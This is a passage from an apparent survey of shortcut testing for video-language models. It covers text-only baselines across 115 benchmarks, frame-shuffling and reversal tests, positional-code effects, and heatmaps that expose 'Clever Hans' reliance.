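Video-language models may also take a shortcut by working out the answer from the question and answer options. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, looked for shortcuts in 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. They gave models only the answer options, then the question too, then other questions from the same benchmark, then a single frame or written captions, and finally shuffled frames or a tenth of the video. They counted a benchmark as broken if the score on any of these tests came within five percentage points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's score with the full set of frames.

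- Models that received no frames broke 35 of the 115 benchmarks.
- One frame came within five points of the full score on 8 of the 78 benchmarks where they ran all the tests of this type, and captions did so on 23.
- With shuffled frames, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy across 51 benchmarks. With a tenth of the video they kept 78%.
- Only 38 benchmarks survived every test.

Without any frames, 34% of the benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 broke, compared with 19% of those released up to 2024. Song and colleagues suggest that the share may have risen because people now use language models to write the questions.

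The effect of video on scores varies widely between benchmarks. On *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), the four highest text-only scores were between 82% and 85%, and adding frames changed them by between −1.8 and +0.3 points. On *Moment-Video* (2026), which asks about very brief events, removing the video lowered six models' scores by 9 to 21 points. When these models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, they got only 1% to 11% right without the video.

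If a benchmark is broken, its questions don't require the video, but a model with access to the video may still use it. To find questions that do require the video, Song and colleagues collected the 840 hardest ones that had resisted their attacks.

| | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| Molmo2-8B | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed set of frames | 56.8% | 21.3% |
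| Claude Opus 5, using tools to inspect the video | 70.6% | 24.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, using tools | 71.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, using tools | 79.3% | 18.7% |
| Human volunteers | 55.0% | 17.5% |

The leading models clearly use video when a question requires it, and they answer these questions better than the volunteers did. The small open models did badly partly because the researchers had used one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, to remove questions it could answer by a shortcut.

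A model can use a video's frames without using their order. *What Happens When* (2025) found that two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 37% of 105 questions about simulated collisions with the frames in order, 40% with them shuffled and 17% with no frames. Seeing the frames improved its accuracy, but having them in order gave no measurable benefit. Across the study's models and datasets, 38 of 41 comparisons showed no clear advantage for the true order.

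A model that has learned to use the order of frames should do worse when that order is scrambled. *ORDO* (2026) trains models on questions whose answers depend on frame order. Shuffling or reversing the clips of TOMATO, a benchmark about time, lowered the original models' scores by about 9 points and the trained models' scores by 24 to 30. On reversed clips, the two trained models gave the opposite answer, such as "decelerating" for "accelerating", in 55% and 47% of cases, compared with 20% and 26% for the original models. The opposite answer is correct for a reversed clip, yet the robustness ratio would make this training look like a failure. The ratio therefore makes sense only when the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged.

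A model can respond sensibly to a reversed video without relying on how the pictures change. A video-language model receives each frame with a code for its position in the sequence. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) reports that changing only these codes made Molmo2 describe a backwards video as if it were running forwards. The model was getting the order from the codes rather than from the pictures. A heatmap of the frames wouldn't show this, and neither would an ordinary reversal test, because there the codes match the order of the pictures.

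### Unnatural clips and changes nobody thought of

An altered clip differs from real footage in more ways than the researcher intends. A cut-out diver against a blur is unlike anything in the training data, and Broomé and colleagues note that their program sometimes cut off part of an arm or a foot. Vasu and colleagues warn that blank frames make a clip less like the footage the network was trained on, and that shuffled frames create movements that never happened. A network may fail for these reasons even if it relied on the right features.

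A second alteration can help separate the causes. Broomé and colleagues also tested clips that kept a whole rectangle around the diver, so no limbs were missing. On average, the ConvLSTM's robustness ratio rose only from 0.23 to 0.27, and the other two networks' ratios hardly changed. Missing limbs can't explain most of the loss, though the blurred background still might. Researchers can also train a network on the altered clips, as Kowal and colleagues did with shuffled ones. If that network does well, the altered clips contain enough information, and the original network's failure more likely reflects what it had learned to use.

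Each test covers only a change that somebody thought of. Song and colleagues state that their 38 surviving benchmarks have resisted only the shortcuts they tried. A network that passes every background-swap test may still depend on the camera's height or on how a particular dataset's clips were trimmed.

### Using maps to choose the alteration

Heatmaps can suggest alterations that standard tests leave out. Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, made heatmaps for a classifier that processes video in short snippets, and noticed that it relied mainly on the frames at the edges of each snippet. None of the usual alterations would have revealed this, because it had nothing to do with people or backgrounds. The researchers traced the effect to the step size used to build the snippets, and raised the classifier's accuracy by adjusting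 that step, without retraining.

*Analysis of Video Feature Learning in Two-Stream CNNs* (2019) reports a similar finding for a network that classifies the swimming movements of young zebrafish. Averaged heatmaps exposed a "Clever Hans" prediction, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Three ways of drawing the heatmaps showed the same problem, so the finding is less likely to come from a fault in one method.

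Similarly, the basketball maps of Li and colleagues give a reason to test the network with the backboard painted out. An odd-looking patch is useful even if it turns out to be harmless, because the test takes little effort. Maps that look fine are the risk, because if the patch falls on the racket, a viewer has no reason to test the network on another court, and a shortcut based on the court may go untested.
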